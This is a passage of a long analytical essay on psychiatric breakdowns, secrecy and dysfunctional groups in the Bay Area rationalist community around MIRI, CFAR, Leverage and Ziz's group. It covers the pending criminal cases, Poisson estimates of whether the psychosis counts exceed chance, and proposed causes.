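| David Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | No trial date as of June 2026; possible death sentence |
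| Felix Bauckholt, January 2025 | Nobody, in the reported cases | A border agent fired the fatal shot |

Questions about whether defendants are fit to stand trial have slowed the California case. A court found Leatham unfit in 2023 and resumed her case in July 2024. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reports that a judge suspended the proceedings against Dao in April 2025. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports the later postponements.

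In the Vermont case, Youngblut's lawyers complained in July 2026 that prosecutors had shared little evidence in 18 months. They feared that evidence on officers' personal phones might disappear, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026). Zajko also faces a federal charge of lying to buy guns, one of which she allegedly gave to Youngblut.

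Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in western Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and LSD. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that a court released Blank on bail a year after the arrests. Their trial was then due in June 2026, but the charges were still pending late that month.

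LaSota is also fighting a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. The Associated Press reported that in 2026 her lawyer questioned her fitness to stand trial and the judge ordered an evaluation. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that by 12 November she was set to represent herself. The authorities describe her as the group's leader, but the charges reported against her do not include murder.

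### Reading the 2021 accounts after the killings

Taylor, Alexander and Taylor's critic all wrote about a year before the attack on Lind, so the killings cannot have influenced their memories of Ziz. Knowing about the killings may affect how people describe the group now.

The killings are weak evidence against CFAR and MIRI. Leatham attended a month-long CFAR fellowship in 2017 and LaSota attended one the next year, but hundreds of other people went through CFAR's programs in that period. Prosecutors in California have alleged two motives, an eviction and a witness's testimony, and neither involves AI. The Pennsylvania prosecutor found it hard to say what the motive there was, and nobody has made clear what Youngblut was doing in Vermont.

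The killings also do not show that Ziz's group caused the earlier suicides, because the group Taylor knew of in 2018 may have been quite different. Snyder and Youngblut, the two people accused of murder in January 2025, were only about 15 in 2018. By the first attack, the four protesters had been criminal defendants for three years, and Leatham had told a judge that she was homeless.

Leatham's court filings suggest that stark moral judgments remained important to at least one member. In 2021 she wrote that a judge who had called her by the wrong pronouns was "evil" and wanted to destroy everything, especially whatever was good. The judge said the mistake was inadvertent. But Leatham was condemning someone else, while Taylor in 2017 thought she herself was evil and was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. Scrupulosity could help explain why a person in this group became suicidal, but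 it doesn't explain an attack on a landlord well.

Taylor's December 2021 defense of Ziz has held up less well. She called Ziz marginalized and said that blaming her for things other people also did was scapegoating. This was a reasonable objection to blaming Ziz alone for a habit of secrecy that Taylor had shared. If the charges are true, though, people who kept their distance from the group may have sensed a danger that Taylor missed. They had much less evidence of it in 2019, when prosecutors did not allege that the protesters had physically attacked anyone.

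## Whether breakdowns were more common than chance would predict

Most people who argued about Taylor's account assumed that psychosis was unusually common around MIRI and CFAR, and disagreed about why. One reader objected that nobody had compared the number of cases with a base rate. This reader had worked at startups and thought that someone could also have found a few breakdowns there and tied them to the company's mission.

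### The counts

Several people have said how many cases they knew of, but they were counting different groups.

| Who counted | Cases | Group covered |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, October 2021 | Herself, at least three other psychiatric hospitalizations, and one person who went to jail | The social circle closest to MIRI and CFAR |
| Taylor, December 2021 | At least two | Former MIRI employees who were not talking much with Vassar or Ziz |
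| PhoenixFriend, October 2021 | At least four | People who had worked in some capacity with CFAR or MIRI and had not listened to Vassar |
| Tyre, October 2021 | None that he knew of | CFAR's past and present staff |
| Salamon, autumn 2025 | Two, during or soon after an event | About 1,800 people who attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer |
| Salamon, autumn 2025 | 11 | The extended Bay Area rationalist community |
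| Lopez, autumn 2025 | Five she could name | The rationalist community, partly from rumor |

Adding these numbers would count some people twice. Four people have written publicly about their own psychosis: Taylor, Zack Davis, Devi Borg and Eric Bruylant (the person who went to jail). The two former MIRI employees in *Occupational Infohazards* must be different people, since Taylor, Davis and Borg all talked a lot with Vassar and Bruylant never worked at MIRI. That makes at least six cases. PhoenixFriend's four probably don't include any of the people who wrote publicly, but could include both MIRI employees. If PhoenixFriend is right, the 2021 accounts describe about eight people with the most possible overlap between the lists and 13 with none.

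Some of the cases may not have been psychosis, because *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* counted psychiatric hospitalizations, and people are also hospitalized for being suicidal or severely depressed. Nobody else has confirmed the four cases PhoenixFriend reported. Taylor had not known about several of them and took this as a sign that people were hiding their episodes. Another commenter pointed out that the cases were still only an allegation and was betting that it was false.

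Tyre's count of zero is weak evidence too, because CFAR never had more than about 11 staff. At the general population's rate, a staff of that size would have one new case roughly every 340 years.

### The ordinary rate

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from around the world and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people aged 18 to 64 each year (margin of error 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, about one person in 80 would have a first episode between those ages.

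Rates vary widely around the average. Jongsma and colleagues found that men had 1.44 times the rate of women, and ethnic minorities 1.75 times the rate of the majority. Earlier reviews had found higher rates among young people and in cities. Studies that used records from a whole health system also found more cases than studies that counted people when they first sought help. Only 8% of the studies came from North America, so the average is a rough guide to the rate in Berkeley.

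The figure also leaves out psychosis that doctors attribute directly to a drug, which has its own diagnosis. Comparing the figure with a list that includes bad reactions to LSD or cannabis makes the list look more unusual than it is. Removing every case that involved a drug would also be wrong, because a drug can set off a lasting disorder that doctors would count in the figure.

### Working out the odds

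If 500 people were close to MIRI and CFAR, three years would amount to 1,500 person-years, and the general rate would predict 0.4 new cases. Sabien suggested about 500 people when he tried to guess whom PhoenixFriend had in mind.

If cases occur independently and the expected number is *m*, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* cases as *m*^*k* *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!. With 0.4 expected cases, there is a 67% chance of none, 27% of one, 5% of two and 0.7% of three. The chance of four or more is about 0.08%, or one group in 1,300. On these assumptions, PhoenixFriend's four cases would be very hard to attribute to chance.

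The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, someone might count everyone who had attended a long CFAR event, close to 2,000 people, and assume that young city dwellers who experiment with drugs have twice the usual risk.

| People followed for three years | Rate compared with the general population | Expected cases | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Same | 0.4 | 1 in 1,300 |
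| 500 | Double | 0.8 | 1 in 110 |
| 2,000 | Same | 1.6 | 8% |
| 2,000 | Double | 3.2 | 40% |

Whether four cases is unusually high depends mostly on who counts as being "around" the organizations. None of the 2021 accounts gives the size of that group.

A few people at very high risk can also change the result. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* reviews earlier research on people with early signs of depressive, bipolar or obsessive-compulsive disorders. In the four studies that followed such people, 12.9 per 1,000 became psychotic each year, almost 50 times the general rate. The studies were small, and the true figure could be three times higher or lower. If just 25 of the 500 people had been at that level of risk, the expected number of cases would rise from 0.4 to about 1.3, and the chance of four or more would rise from one in 1,300 to about one in 20.

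The community may well have attracted people already prone to breakdowns. *Asterisk* reports that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups were in precarious positions, and many were mentally ill, traumatized or unemployed. It argues that the promise of the Sequences appeals most to people with serious problems they are desperate to solve. That description fits the small groups on the edge of the community better than MIRI's staff, who had passed a demanding hiring process.

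The cases among MIRI's staff are also the hardest to explain by chance. If Taylor is right about her two colleagues, at least three former employees became psychotic within a few years. Among 50 employees followed for five years each, we would expect 0.07 cases at the general rate, and about one such workplace in 20,000 would have three or more. Even at four times the usual risk, the odds would be about one in 400. The number 50 is only an illustration, but with 100 employees the odds would still be about one in 2,800 at the general rate. This is the best statistical reason to suspect that something about MIRI, or about the people it hired, raised the risk. However, two of the three cases rely on Taylor's word, and she did not say whether those two people had taken drugs or been ill before.

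### Clusters that people notice afterwards

These odds would be correct if someone had chosen the group and the years before anybody became ill. But people asked about the rate because they had already heard of several cases. If one group in 1,300 has four cases by chance, then a country with thousands of groups will have a few such clusters, and the people in those groups are the ones who will write about them. The United States has far more than 20,000 workplaces with about 50 employees, so some of those will have three cases by chance too.

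People also choose the boundaries of a cluster after seeing the cases. Taylor wrote about 2017 to 2019 because that was when things went wrong. Her list includes someone who worked for neither organization but had attended CFAR events, and she would presumably have left out a similar person who stayed well. A sound calculation would allow for all the other years and social circles that she or someone else might have picked. Nobody can do this exactly, but allowing for them would make the cluster less surprising.

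Gossip can also make breakdowns seem more common than they are. In the 2021 discussion, one commenter said that there was much more reported psychosis among rationalists than among groups such as computer science graduate students. Another suggested that rationalists hear about more people. Someone in a large, talkative network may hear that a friend of a friend had a breakdown four years ago, include it in their count, and then compare that count with the number of breakdowns among their own friends elsewhere. The first commenter proposed checking whether Bay Area rationalists also reported high rates of other things people gossip about, such as plastic surgery. Another check is whether rationalists in other cities reported as much psychosis, and this commenter's impression was that they did not. If that is right, gossip is a less likely explanation, unless most of it is about the Bay Area.

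Stigma, by contrast, leads to undercounting. In a later discussion, someone said they knew people who had been very stable for years after a single episode but still had trouble getting grants or jobs because of it. People in that position have a strong reason to keep quiet, so even a well-connected person will miss some cases.

### The exchange between Lopez and Salamon

The most detailed later discussion took place in autumn 2025, after CFAR announced new workshops with a warning for people prone to mania or psychosis. Lopez took the warning to mean that such episodes happened fairly regularly at workshops. Salamon replied that she knew of two among about 1,800 guests, and Lopez accepted that this was fewer than she had expected.

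One commenter thought that two episodes among 1,800 guests was about what any event of this kind would produce. That is true over several years, since the general rate predicts about one new case every two years among 1,800 people. But Salamon was counting only episodes at a workshop or shortly afterwards. If that means within a month, the general rate predicts 0.04 cases, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 1,300. This comparison is unfair to CFAR, though, because the general rate counts only first episodes. People with a history of illness, like at least one of these guests, relapse much more often than others fall ill for the first time.

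Salamon offered a better comparison, with people who had committed to a workshop but had not yet attended. She knew of one episode in that group, in someone who canceled and told CFAR why. The group is a sensible control because its members resemble the guests in age, interests and willingness to pay for a workshop. But the difference between two cases and one is far too small to mean anything, and others may have canceled without saying they were ill.

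Salamon then listed every full-blown manic or psychotic episode she could easily remember in the wider Bay Area community. She included only people who had held extremely false beliefs about their immediate surroundings for days or longer, such as one who thought entering a certain room would mean death. Most went to a hospital. She counted 11 and expected she had forgotten some and never heard of others.

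Psychedelics or cannabis helped set off five of these episodes and played no part in three. She was unsure about the other three, but one of those people had spent several weeks experimenting with polyphasic sleep during a Leverage internship. By her count, drugs or a reckless sleep experiment helped set off six to eight of the 11. She added that an obvious physical trigger does not rule out other causes that people could have addressed.

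Salamon described the community as several thousand people and was thinking of roughly the past ten years. At the general rate, 2,000 people would have about five new cases in that time, 3,000 would have eight, and 5,000 would have 13. Eleven cases would be surprising in a community of 2,000, where chance would produce that many only about 2% of the time, but not in one of 3,000 or more.

However, her list is probably far from complete. People used to contact her when someone in the community seemed to be in trouble, but she mostly stopped looking out for the wider community around 2018 and left the Bay Area in early 2020. She also believed that many of the worst episodes happened in group houses on the community's edge, where most residents had no job and nobody felt responsible for them. If she knew of only half the cases, the true number would be 22, far too many to be chance in a community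 of 3,000. The rate was therefore probably above average, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Lopez compared the community with the Mormon congregation of her childhood, where she knew of one case, in someone who had taken psychedelics. Salamon found that such congregations usually have 200 to 500 people. One case among 350 people is a similar proportion to 11 among 3,000, so the comparison does not support Lopez's impression that the rationalists were much worse. But a single case is also too little evidence for the opposite conclusion.

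A commenter who ran events for Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, also thought the rate was above average. The commenter attributed this first to selection, arguing that people willing to reject God or expect the end of the world are more likely to be unstable to begin with. The commenter turned away people who showed strong signs of instability, and struggled to think of one severe episode in recent years among people they knew.

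Lopez agreed that selection played a large part but thought that people used it as an excuse. She imagined a martial arts teacher whose students keep tearing a knee ligament. The teacher could say that this kind of student is prone to the injury, or could find out which exercises cause it, warn everyone and throw out the person who encourages the dangerous ones. She thought the community had mostly responded in the first way. Her argument is sound, because a community that knows it attracts vulnerable people has more reason to be careful, even if they would have become ill at least as often elsewhere.

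She was less sure how much CFAR was to blame. She did not know whether its workshops were riskier than other parts of the community, and recognized that she might be judging CFAR harshly because she had come to dislike it. But she thought its leaders' duty extended to the whole community, not just their own events.

Salamon thought CFAR had paid reasonable attention to the danger at its own events. Staff tried to screen out unstable applicants, warned others who seemed to be at some risk, and met during workshops to discuss the guests. About once every three workshops, they advised someone to sleep more, skip classes or avoid drugs, usually because of a minor problem. But she conceded that she had mostly not thought about how CFAR's ideas might affect the rate of psychosis among people outside its events.

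She also said she had successfully campaigned to remove the internal double crux exercise from CFAR's workshops. She had concluded from several anecdotes that it tended to make people less healthy, especially if they used it often. Another participant had found the exercise excellent and seen no such problems. Her account is an admission by CFAR's central figure that one of its own techniques was probably harmful, though it does not show that the exercise caused psychosis.

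### What data would settle the question

A researcher would need a complete list of people, chosen regardless of who became ill. MIRI's former employees and CFAR's attendees from certain years would both work, because the organizations presumably know who they were. An outsider could ask everyone the same questions about episodes, dates, drugs and earlier illness, and promise to publish only totals. People who applied to CFAR but never attended would make a good comparison group.

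Even this survey might not detect a moderate effect. Over five years, 1,800 guests would have an average of 2.4 new cases at the general population's rate and 4.8 at double that rate, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. A tenfold increase would produce about 24 cases, so the survey could at least confirm or rule out an increase that large.

LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog have surveyed their readers, and a commenter in 2021 thought those surveys were better evidence of mental health problems among rationalists than Taylor's cases. In the 2025 discussion, the Lightcone organizer asked whether anyone could provide psychosis figures from such a survey, but Salamon and Lopez continued without any. The readers live all over the world, and people who left the community after a breakdown are unlikely to answer. Still, a survey could compare readers in the Bay Area with those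 elsewhere, and readers who have taken psychedelics with those who haven't.

Lopez and others have suggested investigating each case, as doctors investigate deaths. One commenter objected that this would mean dissecting the life of someone who had just been psychotic, in front of a community that included some unkind people. A confidential study could avoid much of this harm, though outsiders would have to trust whoever ran it.

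The staff survey that Salamon offered to help with in 2021 would have been much narrower, since it was about forced debugging. It could have included a question about psychosis, but CFAR had too few staff for their answers to be much use in estimating the rate. Nobody appears to have published any results.

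## How stakes, secrecy and closeness may have combined

The accounts suggest that high stakes, secrecy and closeness may have combined to cause the breakdowns. When people believe that humanity's survival depends on their work, a small mistake can feel like a moral emergency. Most people with an exaggerated fear eventually mention it to someone who talks them out of it, but a person who has promised secrecy may be unable to discuss it. Quitting could still offer a way out, but it is harder when the same few people are the person's employer, housemates and friends.

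High stakes, secrecy and closeness are each common on their own. Surgeons are responsible for patients' lives, defense engineers keep secrets, and people in small towns work with their relatives. On this explanation, the combination is worse because each condition removes a way of coping with the others.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, considered similar ideas in the August 2025 *Asterisk* essay on rationalist cults. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups in and around the community, including Leverage Research and Ziz's circle. Some were Brennan's former partners or clients. They may have spoken more frankly than they would have to a stranger, but Brennan was not a detached observer.

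The table compares five cases. Its entries follow the people named in the last row, and others dispute many of them.

| | Leverage | Taylor at MIRI | CFAR staff | Vassar's circle | Ziz's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Saving the world through psychology | Human extinction, perhaps within 20 years | Much the same fear, and a need to recruit people | A corrupt society that most people cannot see | The welfare of all sentient life |
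| Secrecy | Teams hid research from each other | Limits on discussing projects | Little | Little reported | A theory shared only under a promise of silence |
| Overlap of work, home and friendship | All three, often in one building | Friends, colleagues and a housemate from one community | Mostly work and friendship | Mostly friendship | Members lived together |
| Power over others' minds | Supervisors acted as therapists | A boss's authority; debugging among friends | Forced debugging of at least three people | Persuasion without formal power | A theory that people are part good, part selfish |
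| Drugs and sleep loss | Very long hours; one intern's sleep experiment | A psychedelic, then three nights without sleep | Three staff members saw no drug habit | Vassar recommended some drugs | Experiments with sleep |
| Outside ties | Often faded | Weakened | Kept up by at least two leading staff | Varied | Largely cut off |
| Outcome | At least three to five very bad experiences; breakup | Psychosis and long depression | Some lasting harm | Several friends became psychotic; cause unclear | Two associated suicides; later killings, with no convictions |
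| Main sources | Curzi, Brennan, Leverage | Taylor | PhoenixFriend, Sabien, Salamon | Alexander, Davis, Bruylant | Taylor, Brennan, prosecutors |

Leverage and Ziz's group have something worrying in nearly every row of the table, and more people were hurt in those two than in any of the others. That fits the explanation, but the table probably leaves out similar groups whose members stayed well.

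### When everything matters

Taylor's fear that a blog post, and eventually a thought, could destroy the world is the clearest example of high stakes turning a small act into an emergency. One person in or near a dysfunctional group described to Brennan tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let one's comrades down. Someone familiar with Ziz's group told Brennan that believing every action has great meaning makes people feel empowered, but is also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person".

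This person also thought that high stakes can make serious matters seem minor. Bloomberg's reporting from March 2023 supports this. A woman who had moved to the Bay Area to work on AI said that when she asked about stories of sexual misconduct by men in the scene, her peers called them minor flaws next to an AI apocalypse. Bloomberg also reported that a CFAR committee had looked into complaints about a volunteer and largely cleared him, calling him an ally who was "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". After two former partners publicly accused him of abuse in 2018, CFAR apologized for a "terribly inadequate" response, dissolved the committee and banned him from its events.

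Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how far to trust the article. One thought parts of it were misleading and that it gave too little evidence to work out what was going on. Another answered that many victims never talk to a reporter, so the true number of cases was probably higher. A woman in the movement objected that people were ignoring good experiences like hers. The committee's mistake is the best-supported part of the reporting, because CFAR admitted it. It suggests that people trying to save the world may judge a man by how useful he is to the cause when they should ask whether he is dangerous.

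But high stakes do not always hurt people, even those who are vulnerable and live in a group house. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he moved into Benton House, its first group house. He would lie in bed in the morning and tell himself that the entire future depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health charities. Looking back, he thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out.

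The comparison between MIRI and Leverage is also evidence against the stakes being the main cause. One of Salamon's colleagues at CFAR thought that MIRI's mission felt more urgent than Leverage's, because MIRI expected AGI soon, and that the pressure around the two might have been similar, but was sure that Leverage had done substantially more harm. If the colleague is right, something other than the stakes explains the difference in harm.

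### Who can say that an idea is wrong?

The damage from secrecy was most obvious at Leverage. Its research groups kept their work secret from each other as well as from outsiders. Brennan points out that the healthier groups therefore could not act as a check on the others. Some groups came to suspect others of sabotaging them, sometimes through demons.

In the discussion of Taylor's first post, a person with a close friend at Leverage described how hard it was to get an outside opinion. This person had promised to keep what the friend told them private, but found it alarming and asked someone outside the group whether it was as bad as it sounded. They shared only three to five sentences of detail. When they admitted this to the friend, the friendship ended for good, and the friend said it would have been better to lie. Most people would not give up a close friendship to find out whether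 they were right to worry.

The evidence is weaker at MIRI. A researcher who was there at almost exactly the same time as Taylor confirmed that some work became secret, but could not recall anyone forbidding them to know broadly what a colleague was doing. Taylor's strongest point is that she found it hard to tell anyone she felt silenced, because explaining why would have meant talking about the subjects people had discouraged her from raising.

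CFAR had little secrecy and still hurt people. Salamon wrote in 2021 that an early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a mental institution. She thought work stress had definitely contributed and CFAR's handling of debugging and trial periods plausibly had too. The person also had an existing condition that CFAR did not know about. Salamon could think of other people with "real scarring" besides the three whose debugging she already regretted. In these cases, the trouble seems to have come from the power some people had over others, which can do harm even when everyone knows about it.

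Free discussion inside a group is also not enough. Taylor thought Leverage's open talk of demons was healthier than the silence around MIRI, but according to Brennan, that talk strengthened the beliefs. "Demons" began as a metaphor for mental habits that pass between people, and many researchers gradually came to believe that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. Eventually, people had to work around others' beliefs about magic even when deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries.

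Brennan's explanation is that people judge whether a belief is reasonable by asking those around them. Someone who meets four people who believe the same nonsense, and nobody who doubts it, will think everyone agrees. The leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, used this deliberately. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several other followers to discuss it with them. If three thought he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. The explanation therefore works better if "secrecy" means a lack of contact with people who disagree, whether or not a rule forbids that contact.

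### What it costs to leave

Closeness also mattered most at Leverage. It handled many researchers' meals, transport and even mail, and members mostly socialized and dated within the group. When debugging brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. This was kind, but some members felt helpless in the outside world once they left. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved those who did not fit from one group to another, so people stayed on even when the methods were harming them or they were harming their colleagues.

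Other rationalists made this worse by making members of Leverage justify or apologize for the organization at parties, where they could not make ordinary small talk about their jobs. As a result, members went to fewer parties and met fewer people who might have questioned what they were doing. Brennan advises anyone with a friend in such a group to keep up normal conversations and not make the friend defend the group.

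What Taylor stood to lose by leaving explains her years of public silence better than it explains her illness. She had already left MIRI when she became psychotic, and she had not lost her friends or her home. The closeness also helped her, because her friends looked after her. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she writes that she and others had grown distant from old friends and family, who did not understand how important the work was. The researcher who overlapped with her found it just as easy to drift into spending all their time with colleagues, but had kept up with family and a social dancing community.

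Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group. She thought a major factor was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. This could help explain why Sabien, a senior employee with friends elsewhere, remembered CFAR as a much freer place than PhoenixFriend did.

The explanation only partly fits Ziz's group. Brennan heard that people who joined it typically disappeared from the internet for months. But Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Curtis Lind, seems to have known Ziz mainly through her blog. If he is guilty, her ideas influenced him without his sharing a house or an employer with the group.

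Brennan thinks the main cause of the violence was those ideas, especially a version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed beliefs more than isolation or manipulation for what went wrong in their own groups. But Brennan is more certain about Ziz's group than the evidence justifies. Brennan calls the evidence about the decision theory "unequivocal", but also concedes that any account of the group's inner life is speculative because there were no former members to interview. Prosecutors have alleged more ordinary motives.

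### Turning inward

A reader of Taylor's post who had never visited the Bay Area described a pattern that adds a fourth factor. In this pattern, a small group decides that the future depends on its work and that nobody else can do it properly. Its members aren't yet the kind of people who make historic discoveries, so they try to become that by removing their inner obstacles. They worry more and more about purity and motives, quarrel with groups much like their own, and have less energy for the problem they set out to solve.

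The reader was skeptical that AI safety research mattered much, but argued that even if it does, having a few people perfect themselves is a bad strategy. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, most attempts will fail, so it is better to have many people try different things. The reader remembered being full of inner turmoil as a graduate student and envying colleagues who got more done without seeming to make a special effort. Someone replied that a few people may be irreplaceable, like a heart or a liver. The reader answered that a larger field is also more likely to find them.

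In her post, Taylor recalls people at MIRI saying that they could develop safe AI faster than the rest of the world combined was developing AGI, largely because they were "actually trying" and others were not. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep checking whether they are actually trying, and debugging was a way to check. Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later told her that some people had that plan, but that others usually accepted those who did not want to change.

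This explanation fits CFAR less well. The former employee who worked there full-time from 2014 to 2016 said it had no group of researchers experimenting on their own minds, because for most of that time it had no research team.

Brennan found a similar pattern by asking people what they did all day. Members of groups that turned out well had learned to drive, written fiction or got a first programming job. Members of the others had spent their time talking about psychology and social dynamics, often within the group. Even inside Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as the one that started Reserve, tended to be healthier. A conversation about motives can go on for ten hours because nobody can prove that they have no selfish motives left, whereas anyone can check whether a program runs.

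CFAR is a partial exception, since its subject was how people think. Brennan believes it avoided the worst outcomes because it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. That account is too generous about how CFAR treated its staff, but it may explain why most workshop guests were not harmed.

Of the proposed causes, this inward focus best distinguishes the worse cases from the better ones. It could also be a symptom, because people who are already unhappy with each other have more to talk about.

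### Was Leverage worse?

Taylor wrote her first post partly to answer a claim that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that kept what happened at Leverage from happening there. She thought this was definitely false because she believed most of the same things had happened around MIRI and CFAR.

She was right about many of the parallels. MIRI had a plan to save the world and believed it was unusually important, and the researcher who overlapped with her confirmed that it held this belief. Colleagues there used to joke about how much humanity's chances would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher. They usually ranked Yudkowsky first, but thought a couple of the others together mattered more than he did. At CFAR, leaders debugged people who worked for them.

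Other parallels between Taylor's and Curzi's accounts are weaker. Curzi quoted a supervisor who ranked Geoff Anders above Kant as a philosopher. Taylor did not remember anyone saying this about Yudkowsky, but guessed that many would have. A friend of Curzi's objected that Taylor had invented the comparison and then asked readers to find the two cases alike. Taylor herself listed differences. MIRI did not overload her calendar, and nobody pressed her to sign an agreement when she left, though she says MIRI had pressed members to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute.

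Habryka, the former Leverage intern who now runs LessWrong, argued that Leverage differed in its isolation and dishonesty. He had heard of members "quarantined from their friends" because they supposedly carried demons that could infect others, and had never heard of anything like it at MIRI or CFAR. He also accused Leverage of telling outright lies and of threatening people to stop them from speaking badly of it, whereas he thought most rationalists had an almost religious respect for the literal truth. He had no objection to intense projects or to psychological experiments that people run on themselves, as long as members are well informed and have room to step back, which lies and threats prevent.

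He apologized for giving no specific evidence, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented it, and told readers not to take such accusations at face value. His distinction is also less clear than it looks. By his own account, the Centre for Effective Altruism had used nondisclosure agreements and legal threats too, and people can mislead others without lying, as Salamon says she did with her staff. But nobody in these accounts describes MIRI or CFAR threatening a critic, and many of their current and former employees criticized them openly in the thread.

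A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR was very confident that the harm at Leverage was more widespread than at MIRI and CFAR, and different in kind. This person had friends at Leverage, had been through charting there, and was close to about half of the people who worked at CFAR between 2017 and 2020. As evidence, they noted that CFAR and MIRI staff were trying to work out the truth in public, while Leverage's people had only defended its reputation. The remark about Leverage's people was too harsh on Anders, who had called Curzi's essay basically honest.

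The researcher who overlapped with Taylor thought the main difference was intent, because MIRI and CFAR had hurt people by accident, while Leverage had done it deliberately to keep control of its members. Brennan's interviewees from Leverage disagreed. They said there was no single wrongdoer, and described a trainer who broke people down in six-hour debugging sessions and could not sleep because being debugged herself gave her panic attacks. The researcher conceded that the accidental harm might have been greater in total.

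Salamon first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. Two colleagues protested that this was misleading, and she partly agreed. She guessed that an ordinary American who watched a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019, and then a random employee of MIRI or CFAR, would be "at least 10x more horrified" by Leverage. The comparison used Leverage's worst team in its worst years. She also thought that an observer's horror is not a good measure of damage, and that CFAR had harmed most employees' "basic human capacities" more than a tenth as much as Leverage had.

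Taylor's claim is therefore right about what went wrong but not about how bad it was. Life was probably much worse for a typical member of Leverage's psychology team than for a typical employee of MIRI or CFAR. The comparison is closer for the people who were hurt most. Taylor knew of several people around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric hospitals and of none from Leverage, though the circle around MIRI and CFAR was much larger.

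### Ordinary workplaces

Salamon said that the average workplace, like CFAR, does more than a tenth as much damage as Leverage did at its worst. She thought schools and jobs teach people to avoid mistakes and to stop thinking for themselves. One critic, who had found normal workplaces "pretty much fine", thought her claim was extreme and unsupported. The critic pointed out that Salamon had spent more than ten years mostly among people close to CFAR, and suspected that she was tempted to believe its problems were universal. Another commenter, with long experience in industry, warned that treating every organization as somewhat bad would make readers too hard on MIRI and CFAR and too easy on Leverage.

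Even Habryka, though, had heard accounts of working at Apple and in the American military that sounded to him at least as harmful as Leverage, with similarly strict secrecy. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder are common enough elsewhere, but they get more attention when someone has a complicated philosophical reason for them.

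This may well be true of bullying, overwork and manipulation, and nobody in the discussion had figures to disprove it. It is less convincing for the combination of conditions. Apple's employees keep secrets from their families, but their managers do not usually act as their therapists or arrange their housing. Soldiers live with their colleagues under extreme pressure, so an army may be the better comparison.

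### The belief without the employer

If belief in the stakes were harmful by itself, it should also hurt people who never worked for any of these groups. Qiaochu Yuan, who told Bloomberg his story, comes close to such a case. He began spending time with rationalists in 2013, while studying for a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he left his program, stopped planning for retirement, and drifted away from friends who were not working to prevent a catastrophe. He said the belief "really distorts your ability to care about anything else". No boss told him to make these changes, but he had a circle of friends who shared the belief.

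Brennan thinks the belief is hardest on people who accept it and cannot help. Most people lack the skills for AI research or policy, and the people most drawn to the Sequences are often too ill or disorganized to acquire those skills. Some are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to another. Others decide that their depression or procrastination is the only thing keeping them from preventing human extinction, and will try anything to fix it. On this view, Taylor's job at MIRI may have protected her from this kind of despair but exposed her to a different kind. Brennan wants the community to be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and to stop treating everyone else's life as pointless.

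However, one of Taylor's former colleagues at MIRI accepted much the same argument about AI but had almost none of her fear of being evil, and Blume got out of bed because of the argument. Believing it can clearly upset people and change how they live, but these cases suggest that it seldom makes someone seriously ill on its own.

Researchers could test this three-part explanation by surveying people who work on AI risk. Besides distress and timelines, they would need to ask whether respondents live with colleagues, can discuss their work with anyone outside it, and could afford to quit. They would also need to ask about respondents' mental health before they took up the subject, since anxious people may find predictions of doom more believable. If the explanation is right, people who expect AGI soon but have outside friends and savings should be doing nearly as well as their skeptical colleagues.
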